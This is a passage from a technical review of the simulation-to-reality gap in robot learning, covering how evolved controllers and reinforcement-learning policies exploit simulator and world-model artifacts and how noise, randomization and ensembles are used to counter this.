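The researchers also worked out why two controllers failed on the real robot, and these cases are more direct evidence about exploits than the averages are. One controller had evolved without noise to avoid obstacles. In simulation it always turned exactly ninety degrees, so it could circle the arena forever and score well. The real Khepera never responds in exactly the same way twice, so its turns were slightly off and it could not settle into the loop. It ended up hitting things because the network was blind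 on one side. The controller had relied on perfect repeatability, an artifact of leaving noise out of the simulator.

The other controller was a light seeker that had evolved with double noise and come to depend on it. It used one light sensor on each side of the robot to drive the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors caught so little light that the network never registered both at once. In simulation, the doubled noise occasionally raised the readings enough to turn both wheels, and the robot moved forward. The real robot had too little noise for this. It jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp, and sometimes backed into the rear wall. Its match scored 2, the lowest of the 30, although its behaviour in simulation had scored 7.

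Too much noise had therefore created a shared artifact, and with it a new exploit.

Evolution without noise also tended to produce hit-or-miss strategies, which scored extremely well or extremely badly depending on where the robot started. Each fitness score was the average of only two trials, so a lucky strategy could beat a sound one. Muratore and colleagues later analysed this small-sample problem as simulation optimization bias. Moderate noise made lucky high scores rarer, but double noise made the scores erratic. Jakobi and colleagues concluded that the noise level has to be right, and they called the support for the 1992 proposal inconclusive.

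### Jakobi's two conditions for transfer

The light seeker's dependence on noise led Jakobi to change the method. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) points out that noise of constant strength is a dependable feature of a simulator, even though each reading is random. Jakobi therefore varied the simulator from trial to trial, so that one trial might be much noisier than the next. Dynamics randomization does the same when it samples its parameters once per episode.

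He also treated simulator features differently according to whether they exist in the real world. The designer first chooses a **base set** of interactions between the robot and its surroundings that are enough for the task, such as how an infrared sensor responds to a nearby wall, and the simulator models these. The simulator will also contain **implementation aspects**, which have no basis in reality but which a controller could still come to depend on. Suppose the designer knows only that a sensor pointed in a certain direction returns a value between 0 and 13. The simulator has to return a specific number. If it always returns 7, the interval belongs to the base set, but the constant 7 is an implementation aspect.

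Jakobi then gave two conditions that a controller should meet.

- A controller is **base set exclusive** if it depends on nothing in the simulator except the modelled base set. To force this, the designer varies the implementation aspects so much between trials that any controller relying on them will sometimes fail.
- A controller is **base set robust** if it tolerates errors in how the simulator models the base set. To force this, the designer varies the modelled interactions slightly, by about as much as the model is likely to be wrong.

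According to Jakobi, a controller that meets both conditions will work on the robot, however crude the simulator. But a crude simulator needs more variation, and evolution may then fail to find any controller that does the task.

Robustness helps a controller tolerate wrong parameter values, but ruling out exploits requires exclusivity. Jakobi's argument for exclusivity applies to "reliably fit" controllers, which score well in every trial. But the evolutionary algorithm selected controllers by their average score over eight or ten trials, which can reward an exploit that sometimes fails. A controller with memory could also be reliably fit without being exclusive, by adapting to each version of an implementation aspect. Jakobi wanted enough variation that ignoring the aspect would be the only practicable strategy, but variation alone doesn't guarantee this.

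In practice, the designer also has to know which features are artificial before varying them. Jakobi called this the hardest part of the method, because most implementation aspects are by-products of modelling and can be hard to spot. He also required that the different versions of an aspect have nothing in common, since a controller could rely on whatever they shared. One of his simulators consisted of two small look-up tables and about 300 lines of code, so he could go through its features one by one. A general physics engine is far too large for that. The size threshold in PhysX that caused cans to fly out of baskets was an implementation aspect in Jakobi's sense, and an engineer who didn't know about it could not have chosen to vary it.

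### A memory task, a gantry and an eight-legged robot

Jakobi first tried the method on a memory task for a Khepera robot. The robot drove down a corridor, passed a light shining from the left or right, and at a T-junction had to turn towards the side where the light had been.

The simulator contained no T-junction. When the robot had gone far enough down one corridor, the program moved it to the middle of another and turned it to face the wall. This left a solid wall behind the robot, where a real maze has the opening it would have just come through. Jakobi treated the readings from that wall as an implementation aspect. The sensors facing it returned their maximum value in some trials, low values in others, and random values in others. He also varied the corridors' width between 13 and 23 cm, the first corridor's length between 40 and 60 cm, and the robot's starting angle. To make controllers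 robust, he added an error of up to 1 cm per second to the wheel speeds, which stayed constant within each trial, and varied the response of the infrared sensors.

Evolution took about four hours, during which the program simulated the equivalent of 17 months of driving. Jakobi ran one of the resulting networks 60 times on the real robot, in corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide. It turned the correct way every time, even though the narrowest corridor was 2 cm narrower than any in training.

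His next robot was the Sussex gantry, a camera assembly that hangs from a frame and moves around an arena like a small wheeled robot. It had to approach a white triangle on a black wall and ignore a white square, while lamps overhead flashed at different frequencies. Other researchers had earlier evolved controllers on the real gantry over about 36 hours. Those controllers succeeded about 80% of the time under suitable lighting and failed completely when the lamps flashed.

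Jakobi built very few assumptions about the camera into his simulator. A pixel aimed at the wall returned a grey value from 0 to 13, and a pixel aimed at either shape returned a value from 14 to 15. Within those limits, the values varied over time in some trials, changed as the robot turned in others, and stayed constant in others. Pixels aimed at the floor or ceiling could return any value, so a controller could not rely on them. He also varied the robot's momentum, the alignment of its mirror and the positions of the shapes' corners.

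On the real gantry, with the lamps flashing, the evolved network steered the robot to the triangle in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and in 97 of 100 with it on the left. In the three failures with the triangle on the left, the robot missed it on the first turn and ran out of time.

These are impressive results for such crude simulators, but neither experiment had a version without random variation, so we cannot tell how much the variation contributed. The earlier gantry controllers are a poor baseline because they evolved on the hardware rather than in simulation and used a different kind of network. Jakobi first tried the older kind of network but abandoned it because it never produced a reliable controller in his randomized simulator.

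Jakobi got the third robot to walk without varying the simulator at all. It was an eight-legged robot about 30 cm long, with 16 motors, and it had to walk around and to back away from obstacles. *Running Across the Reality Gap* (Jakobi, 1998) describes a simulator that was accurate only while the robot walked properly. If the legs clashed or the belly dragged, the simulated motion bore little relation to what would really happen. The fitness score penalized dragging and instability, so good controllers kept to movements that the simulator modeled accurately.

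That simulator had an obvious artifact. A leg pushed the robot along even when it was in the air, although it pushed less the higher it was. The robot therefore moved best by keeping its legs low while they pushed in the right direction and lifting them high while they swung back, which is also how a real robot walks. The artifact was present in every trial but did not lead to an exploit, because the behaviour that scored best in the simulator also worked under real physics.

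Jakobi reported that the evolved controllers made the real octopod walk satisfactorily, but he gave no measurements, since the robot had no sensors to record its leg positions. He also mentioned a bug in the early code that applied the penalty for instability practically at random. Controllers evolved with the bug walked well too. The octopod experiment is therefore evidence for choosing the simulator and the fitness score carefully, but it doesn't test randomization.

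### Too much noise or too little

The claim that too much noise is safer than too little has circulated since the 1990s. In the introduction to *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* (1998), Meeden presents it as a finding of earlier studies, including the Khepera experiment of 1995. She explains that a learning algorithm may exploit spurious regularities when there is too little noise.

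The Khepera marks hardly support this. Double noise gave a slightly better match than no noise on obstacle avoidance (6.8 against 6.2) and a slightly worse one on light seeking (5.4 against 5.6). With five controllers in each group, neither difference is strong evidence. The worst failure came from too much noise.

Meeden's own experiment compared kinds of noise. Simulators usually gave each sensor independent noise, but she found that real sensors often fluctuate together. When she placed two light sensors an inch apart and lit them with a bulb two feet away, their readings had a correlation of 85%, although each ran on its own controller board and battery. At one foot the correlation was 5%. She therefore built a noise model that gave neighbouring sensors a shared component as well as independent ones.

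She tested it on a Khepera robot that had to keep facing a lamp and keep turning, while a disturbance changed its heading every fifth step. For each noise model, she evolved controllers in simulation ten times, tested the best ones on the robot, let evolution continue there, and tested again. Controllers from both noise models lost a good deal of fitness when first moved to the robot, and the difference between the models was not statistically significant. After further evolution on the robot, the average fitness was as follows.

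| Overall noise in simulation | Partly shared noise | Independent noise |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| 10% | 0.770 | 0.757 |

At 5% noise, the advantage of the partly shared model was statistically significant. Within each model, the lower noise level did slightly better. There was no condition without noise, so her results can't settle whether too much noise is better than too little, though if anything they favour the smaller amount. They suggest that the structure of the noise matters. Increasing independent noise alone never reproduces the correlation between real sensors, which is missing from the simulator.

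Meeden also noticed a drawback of Jakobi's method. If the designer makes everything outside the base set unreliable, evolution can no longer discover useful features of the real world that the designer did not think of.

### Noise in the controller

Much later, Adam Stanton of Keele University tried to get the benefits of Jakobi's method without having to decide which parts of the simulator to vary. In *Stochastic Ontogenesis in Evolutionary Robotics*, he added noise to the controller instead. Each time the program built a neural network from its genetic code, it changed the connection weights by small random amounts. A controller could do well consistently only if it worked despite these changes.

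A simulated four-legged robot had to climb over a wall of varying height and reach a target. Stanton ran evolution 20 times for each condition, with 5,000 generations per run. To imitate the reality gap, he then ran new tests in which friction, fixed at 2.0 during evolution, varied randomly around that value with a standard deviation of 1.0.

When the wall heights in training were random, controllers evolved with noise beat those evolved without it about 76% of the time under varying friction. But they also won about 75% of the time under fixed friction, so most of that advantage did not come from the change in friction. Runs in which the wall rose and fell in a regular cycle during training give a better comparison. In those runs, the two kinds of controller did equally well at fixed friction, and only those evolved without noise got worse when friction varied.

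The paper reports some p-values below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Comparing 20 runs with 20 others cannot produce values that small, so the calculation must have treated the many tests of each controller as independent. The p-values therefore understate the real uncertainty.

Stanton's experiment used no real robot, and varying friction tests only whether a controller tolerates wrong parameter values. Every trial used the same physics engine and contact solver, so a controller that exploited the solver could have done well in all of them. Stanton acknowledges this limit, saying that the results support his method as a route to base set robustness but do not establish exclusivity.

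### Selecting for agreement with the robot

Koos and colleagues developed a different method, the transferability approach, which occasionally runs a controller on the real robot and measures how far its behaviour departs from the simulation. The program learns from these runs to predict which other behaviours the simulator reproduces accurately. Evolution then selects for both high fitness and good predicted agreement with the robot.

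They compared this approach with a noise-based method modelled on Jakobi's in two tasks, navigation with a wheeled robot and walking with a four-legged robot. They reported that, for both robots, about ten runs on the hardware were enough to find controllers that performed well and transferred.

The important difference for exploits is that the designer does not have to identify the artifact. When the real robot runs a gait that depends on a shared artifact, its behaviour will not match the simulation, and the program can then steer evolution away from similar gaits. But with only about ten runs on the real robot, the program's predictions are guesses for any gait that differs much from those already tried, and a new exploit may be such a gait.

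## Experiments in learned simulators

Koos and colleagues had to run a robot to find out how far a controller's behaviour departed from the simulation. The same check can take almost no effort with a **learned simulator**, also called a world model. This is a neural network that researchers train on recordings of an environment to predict what happens next, and then use in place of a physics engine. If the environment is itself a computer game or a physics simulation, they can run a policy in both the environment and the learned simulator and compare the scores. Learned simulators also have many artifacts for a policy to exploit, because their predictions are unreliable in situations that the recordings rarely cover.

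### Fireballs that vanish

Ha and Schmidhuber (*World Models*, 2018) built a learned simulator of Take Cover, a level of the game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player, whose score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The level counts as solved when the average score over 100 games exceeds 750.

The researchers recorded 10,000 games played with random actions. One network compressed each frame into 64 numbers. A second network used those numbers, the player's action and its own memory of the game so far to learn to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the player dies. An evolutionary algorithm then trained a small controller entirely inside the predicted game.

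In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from shooting at all in some games. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear. These movements don't work in the real game. The exploit was easier to find because the controller received the prediction network's memory as an input, which the researchers compare to seeing inside the game engine. A robot policy normally gets only sensor readings, so it has a less direct way to exploit a physics engine's errors.

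Ha and Schmidhuber tried to make exploits harder to find by making the predictions more random. Their network gives probabilities for several possible next frames, and the program samples one. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random the sampling is. In the usual formula, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a monster has a 1% chance of shooting at some step when τ = 1. At τ = 1.3 the chance rises to nearly 3%, and at τ = 0.1 it falls to about 10⁻²⁰, so the monster virtually never shoots.

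A separate controller was trained at each of five temperatures and then run in the real game. The figures after ± show the spread between games.

| Temperature | Score in learned simulator | Score in real game | Difference in averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1893 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1864 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 | −174 |
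| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers nearly reached the maximum score in the learned simulator but did slightly worse in the real game than a random policy, which scored 210 steps. Most of the gap between simulated and real scores closed between temperatures 0.5 and 1. At 1.15, the controller scored higher in the real game than in the simulator. At 1.30, the two scores were almost equal, but the real score was 339 steps lower than at 1.15, so the controller with the smallest gap was not the best one. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that too much randomness makes the simulator too hard to learn in. The controller trained at 1.30 was more consistent from game to game than the one trained at 1.15, though.

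The low-temperature rows provide little evidence about the fireball trick. At τ = 0.1 the monsters never shoot, whatever the player does. This artifact gives almost any controller a near-perfect score, so training fails because it doesn't reward dodging or any other particular behaviour.

The gap between the scores also depends on how hard the learned game is. At a temperature of 1.15, a controller might gain 200 steps by making fireballs vanish and lose 374 to random deaths that would not happen in the real game. The gap would still be the −174 shown in the table. Counting the vanished fireballs at each temperature would separate the two effects.

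The spread in the table is between games, not repeated training runs, so it doesn't show how much a second run at the same temperature would differ. This matters because Wellmer and Kwok (2021) report in *Dropout's Dream Land* that they could not reproduce the temperature results.

### Dropping parts of the network

Temperature adds randomness to a single simulator. Wellmer and Kwok wanted many different simulators, as in domain randomization, but a neural network has no friction coefficient to vary. They instead used dropout, a common training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network. They dropped each unit of the prediction network with 5% probability while training it, and with 10% probability while training the controller inside it. The network predicts slightly different outcomes depending on which units are dropped, so each pattern of dropped units is in effect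 a different simulator.

They tested the method on Take Cover and on CarRacing, a driving game that awards points for covering track tiles. The table gives scores in the real games, with a fixed number of track tiles in CarRacing.

| Simulator used to train the controller | Take Cover | CarRacing |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 849 ± 499 | 399 ± 135 |
| Dropout, new pattern every step | 933 ± 552 | 625 ± 289 |
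| Dropout, new pattern every episode | 786 ± 469 | 601 ± 197 |
| Dropout added only after the network was trained | 339 ± 90 | −43 ± 52 |

Using a new dropout pattern at every step raised the score by about 10% on Take Cover and 57% on CarRacing. This gain came from varying the simulator while the controller trained, not from more accurate predictions. On held-out recordings, the network trained with dropout predicted no better than the ordinary one for Take Cover and worse for CarRacing. When the researchers trained the network with dropout but turned dropout off while the controller trained, the controller scored −36 on CarRacing.

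Wellmer and Kwok suspect that the variety made the simulator's errors harder to exploit. That is plausible, but scores in the real game measure only transfer, which could also improve because the controller had learned to tolerate ordinary prediction errors that never benefited it.

Dynamics randomization usually keeps one draw for a whole episode, so the third row is the closer parallel. Compared with no dropout, its results are much better on CarRacing but worse on Take Cover. The last row shows that careless variation can do harm. A network trained without missing units predicts nonsense when some are removed, and the controller then learns a different task.

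In CarRacing, adding a small amount of random noise to the predicted state raised the score from 399 to 455, about a quarter of the gain from dropout. A larger amount cut it to 147.

### One learned model against several

Training several separate networks also provides variety, but it takes more computation. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) did this in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* for six simulated bodies, from a swimmer to a humanoid, with the MuJoCo engine as the "real" environment. In each round, the policy collected a few thousand time steps of experience in MuJoCo, the networks trained on all the data so far to predict the next state, and the policy then trained on their predictions.

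With a single network, the researchers observed exploitation on the swimmer. The policy's predicted return rose during each round of training while its return in MuJoCo fell. They explain that training pushes the policy towards states it has rarely visited, where the network's errors can inflate the predicted return. Testing the policy from new starting states did not solve the problem, because the same faulty network still predicted the returns.

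They then trained several networks on the same data, varying only the random initial weights and the order of the data. They picked one network at random to predict each step, and ended a round of policy training once the policy was improving on fewer than 70% of the networks. Performance in MuJoCo rose with each increase from one network to 5, 10 and 20, most clearly on the two harder bodies, Half Cheetah and Ant. The number of networks affected both the predictions and the stopping rule, so this comparison does not show how much each contributed.

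The break-even condition for exploits suggests why numbers help. Suppose each of K networks has its own error, and the program uses one network per episode. An exploit of one network then works in a share 1/K of the draws, and it pays only if

$$g > (K-1)\,l,$$

where g is the gain in those draws and l the loss in the others. With one network, any gain is enough. With five, the gain has to be more than four times the loss, and with twenty, more than nineteen times.

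Kurutach and colleagues compared ways of combining five networks and found that the policy could still overfit to one or more of them when each episode used a single network. Switching networks at every step was the most robust method. An exploit that takes several steps must then keep working when the network changes. Taking the mean or median of the five predictions did not prevent overfitting, and performance on Half Cheetah fell late in training. An average prediction is itself a single simulator with its own errors. Wellmer and Kwok got a similar result when they averaged the predictions from ten dropout patterns. Their controller did no better at CarRacing than a random policy.

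However, their test of separately trained networks seems to contradict Kurutach and colleagues. Switching between two networks every episode gave about the same CarRacing score as using a single network (398 against 399), and switching every step gave −78. This is probably because each network carries a memory from step to step in its own internal code, which the other network cannot use. The networks in the MuJoCo study predicted physical quantities such as joint angles, so any of them could continue from another's prediction. With only two networks, an exploit also survives whenever it gains more in one than it loses in the other.

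### Fitting the physics and perturbing it

*PIN-WM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the equations of rigid-body physics and learns only their parameters. A robot pushes an object in a straight line while a camera records it. The program then adjusts the object's mass, inertia, friction and bounciness until the simulated images match the video. To allow for remaining errors, the researchers sample each parameter within 10% of its fitted value and vary the object's simulated lighting in the same way.

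They trained policies to push an object to a target position and to flip it over by poking it. Success rates were as follows.

| Training simulators | Push, simulated test | Flip, simulated test | Push, robot | Flip, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad ranges, no fitting | 33% | 32% | 10% | 25% |
| Fitted values, no variation | 92% | 70% | 65% | 60% |
| Fitted values, varied by 10% | 97% | 83% | 75% | 65% |

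Most of the improvement came from fitting. The variation added 5 to 13 percentage points. All the robot percentages are multiples of five, which suggests about twenty trials each, so the gains on the robot may amount to one or two trials. Lighting and physics also varied together, so the gain may not be due to the physics alone. Li and colleagues say the broad ranges did badly because they made the task too hard to learn.

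The method is much closer to dynamics randomization than dropout is. Like dynamics randomization, it can leave policies relying on errors in the contact equations, because all the variants share those equations.

### Recent exploits of learned simulators

Current learned simulators are far larger than the Doom network, but policies still exploit them. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht et al., 2026) trained a network with 1.4 billion parameters on 16.5 hours of video and commands from a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The task was to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. In one exploit, the policy moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grip. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it.

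To fix this, the researchers ran the exploiting policies on the real robot, recorded what happened, and trained the simulator further on the new data. They did not use randomization. After seven rounds and 4.4 more hours of recordings, the two tricks no longer worked in their comparison of predictions before and after. The final policy lifted the box in 8 of 10 trials on the robot. A policy trained in the same simulator with PPO, a standard algorithm, lifted it in only 1 of 10, so repairing the simulator was not enough by itself.

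The study also suggests that sampling a model's predictions may not reveal its errors. For a smaller network, the spread among eight sampled predictions was only 0.275 times the size of the error, compared with 0.665 times for the large one. Amigo and colleagues call the smaller network "confidently wrong". Its samples mostly contain the same mistake, and policies trained in it failed every trial on the robot.

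A policy can exploit errors in its simulator and still improve on the real robot. *PlayWorld* (2026) describes robot policies that partly collapsed into actions that earned high predicted reward but made no sense in reality. It also reports that training in a flawed simulator could improve performance on the robot, as long as the false predictions did not dominate the updates that mattered for real behaviour.

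*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect such problems. It calls a simulator exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in reality. For environments with finitely many states and actions, and excluding cases where every policy scores the same, the paper proves that if the available policies include all small variations of some policy, either the simulator's ranking of the policies matches the real one exactly or at least one pair is reversed. The result still applies when the simulator chooses randomly among several networks at every step, because for a policy that sees the full state, this is equivalent to a single simulator whose probabilities are the average of the networks' probabilities.

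This is less serious than it sounds, because the reversed pair may be two bad policies that training would never choose, and the definition also covers reversals caused merely by a wrong friction value. The paper also derives a "safe horizon", a limit on how far ahead one can plan without risking a reversal larger than a chosen tolerance. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports a result consistent with this, using a method that predicts only a short way ahead and replans at every step. On a task that involved swinging up a two-link pendulum, predicted and actual returns differed little, which the paper tentatively attributes to the short horizon and the replanning.

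Other recent methods try to find the simulator's bad predictions. *HaWMPO* (2026) adds a network that scores how far a predicted sequence departs from plausible behaviour, and gives less plausible sequences less influence on the policy. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose asking people which of two predicted sequences looks more physically realistic and correcting the simulator accordingly. They focus the questions on places where an ensemble of networks disagrees. In simulated mazes of 10 by 10 cells, 1,600 answers raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when they chose the places at random. A program that knew the true rules gave the answers, so the experiment did not test human judgement. Errors that all the networks share would also attract few questions, because the method selects questions by disagreement.

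### Why physics engines are different

Separately trained networks tend to disagree mainly where training data are scarce, because their predictions there depend more on the random initial weights. Policies also find many of their exploits in these regions. An ensemble therefore varies the simulator's predictions roughly where they are wrong, even if nobody knows what the errors are. Jakobi's method, by contrast, required the designer to identify the artificial features first.

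Dynamics randomization in a physics engine lacks this advantage, because the engine's bugs are present for every set of sampled parameters. The closest equivalent to an ensemble would be several engines with independently written contact solvers. Even then, any approximation common to all the engines would remain, just as several networks can make the same error because of a gap in the recordings they were all trained on.

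Random transitions also differ from randomized physical parameters, although both are called randomization. At a high temperature, a fireball may appear at any step, and the controller cannot predict when from its observations. A policy with memory can, however, infer a friction coefficient that stays fixed for the whole episode. The success at τ = 1.15 is therefore poor evidence about varying friction. It is more relevant to random pushes or noise in the motor commands. These might disrupt a stamping gait that exploits a contact artifact through exact timing, even if the artifact is present in every draw, but they would also penalize a gait that needs the same precision without exploiting the artifact.

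## Robot trials with and without randomized dynamics

Hardware comparisons often use ten to thirty trials per policy because a robot has to run each trial in real time and can break, whereas researchers can easily test a Doom controller on hundreds of games.

A typical hardware ablation trains one policy with randomization and another without it, then runs both on the robot. If only the randomized policy works, the other may have failed because it exploited a simulator artifact or for another reason, such as specializing in one friction value. Scores in simulation can help distinguish these cases. A policy that relies on an artifact should outscore one that doesn't in the unrandomized simulator, then lose that lead once researchers remove the artifact. A policy that has specialized in one friction value may also have a lead there, but it keeps that lead after the artifact is removed. Researchers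 therefore need each policy's score in the simulator it trained in and in a version without the artifact, as well as its results on the robot.

### Pushing a puck with a Fetch arm

One reason Peng and colleagues give for randomizing dynamics is that policies trained by deep reinforcement learning are prone to exploit a simulator's idiosyncrasies and so learn behaviours that are infeasible in the real world. They cite two earlier papers for this and do not measure such exploitation in their own experiments.

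The researchers varied 95 parameters of a simulated Fetch arm in MuJoCo. Besides the link masses, puck friction and random waits between actions described earlier, they multiplied each joint's damping by 0.2 to 20 and the joint controller's gains by 0.5 to 2, and moved the table up or down by as much as 2 cm. The puck's mass ranged from 0.1 to 0.4 kg (the real puck weighs about 0.2 kg). They added noise to the observations at every step. The policy lost a point at each step unless the puck was within 7 cm of its target. Training took about 100 million steps, or more than six weeks of simulated time.

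The researchers compared four policies. One had a recurrent memory, one saw the last eight states and actions, and two saw only the current state. They trained one of the two current-state policies without randomization. The simulation scores below come from randomized simulators, and the robot counts are calculated from the reported rates.

| Policy | Training | Success in randomized simulation | Success on the robot |
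|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent memory | Randomized | 91% | 89% (25 of 28) |
| Last eight states and actions | Randomized | 87% | 70% (14 of 20) |
| No memory | Randomized | 83% | 67% (8 of 12) |
| No memory | Not randomized | 51% | 0% (0 of 10) |

Randomization alone had a large effect, raising the success rate of policies without memory from 0% to 67%. If the two policies had been equally good on the robot, all eight successes would have come from the randomized one only about once in 650 times. The policies in the first and last rows differ in memory as well as in training, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of randomization. Adding recurrent memory raised the success rate further, from 67% to 89%, but this benefit is less certain with so few trials.

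The results in simulation (91%) and on the robot (89%) may be close partly because episodes on the robot lasted 200 steps, twice as long as in training. This gave the policy more time to correct a bad push.

The table does not show the unrandomized policy's score in the fixed simulator where it trained, so we cannot tell whether it had the lead that an exploit would give it. It succeeded in about half of the randomized simulators, so its method did not depend on having exactly the default masses and friction. Ordinary differences between the real and simulated arms are a plausible cause of its complete failure on the robot. When the researchers sent both arms the same sequence of joint targets, the joints followed clearly different paths. A policy with no experience of such differences could miss the puck without having used an artifact.

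### Leaving out one source of variation

Peng and colleagues also trained recurrent policies with one source of variation removed at a time, and ran them on the robot.

| Left out of training | Success on the robot |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 89% (25 of 28) |
| Variation in link mass | 64% (14 of 22) |
| Variation in puck friction | 48% (13 of 27) |
| Random time between actions | 29% (5 of 17) |
| Observation noise | 25% (3 of 12) |

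Peng and colleagues attribute the two largest drops to latency and sensor noise. But random timing and noise during training would also disrupt an exploit that needs exact timing, such as a push that hits the puck just as the contact solver produces too much force. The drops on the robot therefore don't show whether the ablated policies failed because they could not handle delay or because they had learned such an exploit.

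The friction result is ambiguous for a different reason. Training with fixed friction doesn't reward a policy for inferring friction from the puck's motion. When the real puck slides differently, the policy may push it incorrectly. That would be a failure to adapt, and it would happen even if the simulator's contact physics were perfect.

In a further trial, the researchers attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, which lowered its friction and changed how it touched the table. The fully randomized policy still succeeded 91% of the time. Its success on the robot therefore did not depend on fine details of how MuJoCo models a hard puck on a flat table, although it could still have used those details when they were available.

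The policy also learned to press on one side of the puck, tip it partly up and then slide it to the target. Peng and colleagues describe this as one of the clever strategies the policy used for fine adjustments, but someone watching only the simulation might have taken it for an exploit of the contact model. Odd behaviour is a reason to investigate, though it may turn out to be physically realistic.

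### Physics and unmodelled effects on a robot hand

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI's study of a robot hand that rotates objects, removed variation in larger groups. The researchers trained five policies: one with all the variation, one without observation noise, one without randomized physics, one without the effects they had added because the simulator did not model them, and one in the basic simulator.

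This design separates two kinds of simulator error that the Fetch study mostly did not separate. Randomizing physical parameters prepares a policy for errors in their values, while the added effects approximate physics the simulator leaves out. The OpenAI researchers call these additions vital for transfer. Removing observation noise had a less clear effect than removing either of the other groups, whereas on the Fetch arm it caused the largest drop in performance. The researchers kept the noise because it mattered once they combined the controller with a vision system.

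If a simulator omits a physical effect, adding even a rough version of it can reduce the reward for behaviour that depends on the omission. But better results on the robot hand do not show that any policy had been exploiting the omission.

The study also plotted each policy's progress in its own training environment. Policies learned faster in the easier environments, and without randomization the hand needed about three years of simulated experience to learn to rotate an object. One would expect faster learning in an easier simulator whether or not the policy exploits simulator artifacts, since it has fewer situations to master. The plots show only one training run per condition, though the researchers say they saw almost no instability in training.

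### A four-legged robot that transferred without randomization

*Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (Xie, Da and colleagues, 2020) reported the opposite of the Fetch arm result. Its policies learned to trot and pace in a simulator with fixed dynamics, then walked on a real Laikago, a four-legged robot made by Unitree, without further training. In an earlier study by Peng and a different group of co-authors, policies for similar gaits on the same robot model had failed when transferred directly.

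Before the hardware trials, Xie and colleagues measured how much disturbance the policies could withstand. They added weight, weakened the joint controller, delayed the commands, and tilted the ground until the robot could no longer stay balanced for ten seconds. They averaged the simulated results over three trained policies per gait, but tested only one per gait on the robot to protect the hardware.

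| Largest disturbance survived | Trot, simulation | Trot, robot | Pace, simulation | Pace, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added weight | 9 kg | 10 kg | 20 kg | 8 kg |
| Delay | 17 ms | 16 ms | 17 ms | 16 ms |
| Uphill slope | 11° | 4° | 13° | 4° |
| Downhill slope | 6° | 6° | 11° | 6° |

The policies trained with fixed dynamics tolerated errors in body mass and delay much larger than the likely ones. The manufacturer's figure for the body's mass is typically within 5% of the true value, and the robot's delay is usually below 4 ms. These policies therefore did not depend on one exact set of values.

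The simulator still did not match the robot in every respect. Both gaits climbed much steeper slopes in simulation than on the robot, and the pacing robot carried less than half the load it carried in simulation. Weaker motors or poorer grip on the real robot could explain this, as could a contact artifact that helps a simulated foot on a slope. The researchers did not look for the cause. They also left out tests of ground friction because they had not found it to be a significant problem for transfer. Staying upright for ten seconds is also a lenient standard, since a robot can meet it without walking at the commanded speed.

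### Soft joints, velocity estimates and a reference gait

Xie and colleagues looked for design choices that could explain why their robot succeeded where the earlier one had failed. One was the stiffness of the joints. The policy outputs target angles, and a controller turns the difference between target and actual angle into a torque:

$$\tau = k_p(j_d - j) - k_d\,\dot{j},$$

where j_d is the target angle, j the actual angle, and k_p and k_d are gains. The earlier study used a k_p of 220, while Xie and colleagues used 40. If a foot lands late and leaves a joint 0.1 radians from its target, the first term produces 4 newton-metres at a gain of 40 but 22 at a gain of 220. With soft joints, a small error in the simulated moment of contact causes only a small error in force.

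To test this, they trained trotting policies with a gain of 160, with and without randomization. They also trained softer pacing policies that did not receive an estimate of the body's velocity. The randomization varied mass by 20%, inertia by 50%, joint gain by 20 units either way, and delay from 0 to 20 ms. They then tested the policies on the robot.

| Policy | Not randomized | Randomized |
|---|---|---|
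| Trot, soft joints | Walks, up to 1.1 m/s | Walks, up to 0.9 m/s |
| Trot, stiff joints | Fails | Fails |
| Pace, no velocity estimate | Fails | Fails |

In these trials, the outcome depended on the controller's design, and randomization did not fix either bad design. The pacing robots without a velocity estimate could not control their sideways motion and often fell over. Adding sideways pushes during training did not help, which suggests that the policies needed more information rather than more practice with disturbances.

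The stiff trotting robot's failure may have involved a simulator artifact. Its motion was sensitive to contact timing, and it sometimes kicked a foot backward before the foot had landed, because the policy relied on touchdown happening when it did in simulation. The randomization never changed the contact solver, so the policy could have learned that solver's timing. But slightly uneven ground or a leg that swings late would cause the same kick without any simulator artifact. To separate these explanations, one would have to change the contact solver and see whether the simulated robot also kicked.

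The reward probably reduced the benefit of exploits in all of these experiments. The policy earned up to one point per step for matching a reference gait, with 0.4 points for the joint angles and 0.3 each for the body's position and orientation. A stamping gait that drew extra speed from the floor would have run ahead of the reference and lost points. The gain g in the break-even condition would therefore have been close to zero or negative, and an exploit with no gain isn't worthwhile even if every draw contains the artifact. A smaller exploit could still have helped the robot match the reference, which only roughly described a gait. But the reward cannot explain the successful transfer by itself, because the earlier Laikago study also used reference motions.

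Other features of the setup may also have helped on the real robot. It received new joint targets every 4 ms instead of every 26 ms. A filter smoothed these targets, and the operators added an offset to correct drift in the estimated velocity. These measures made the robot easier to control, regardless of what the policy had learned in simulation.

### What randomization cost the Laikago

Randomization also had unwanted effects. For pacing without a velocity estimate, it raised the tolerable delay in simulation from 12 to 38 ms, more than the robot needed, since its real delay was below 4 ms. It also reduced the weight the robot could carry from 18 to 9 kg, although mass was one of the randomized parameters, and the sideways push it could survive from 22 to 13 newtons.

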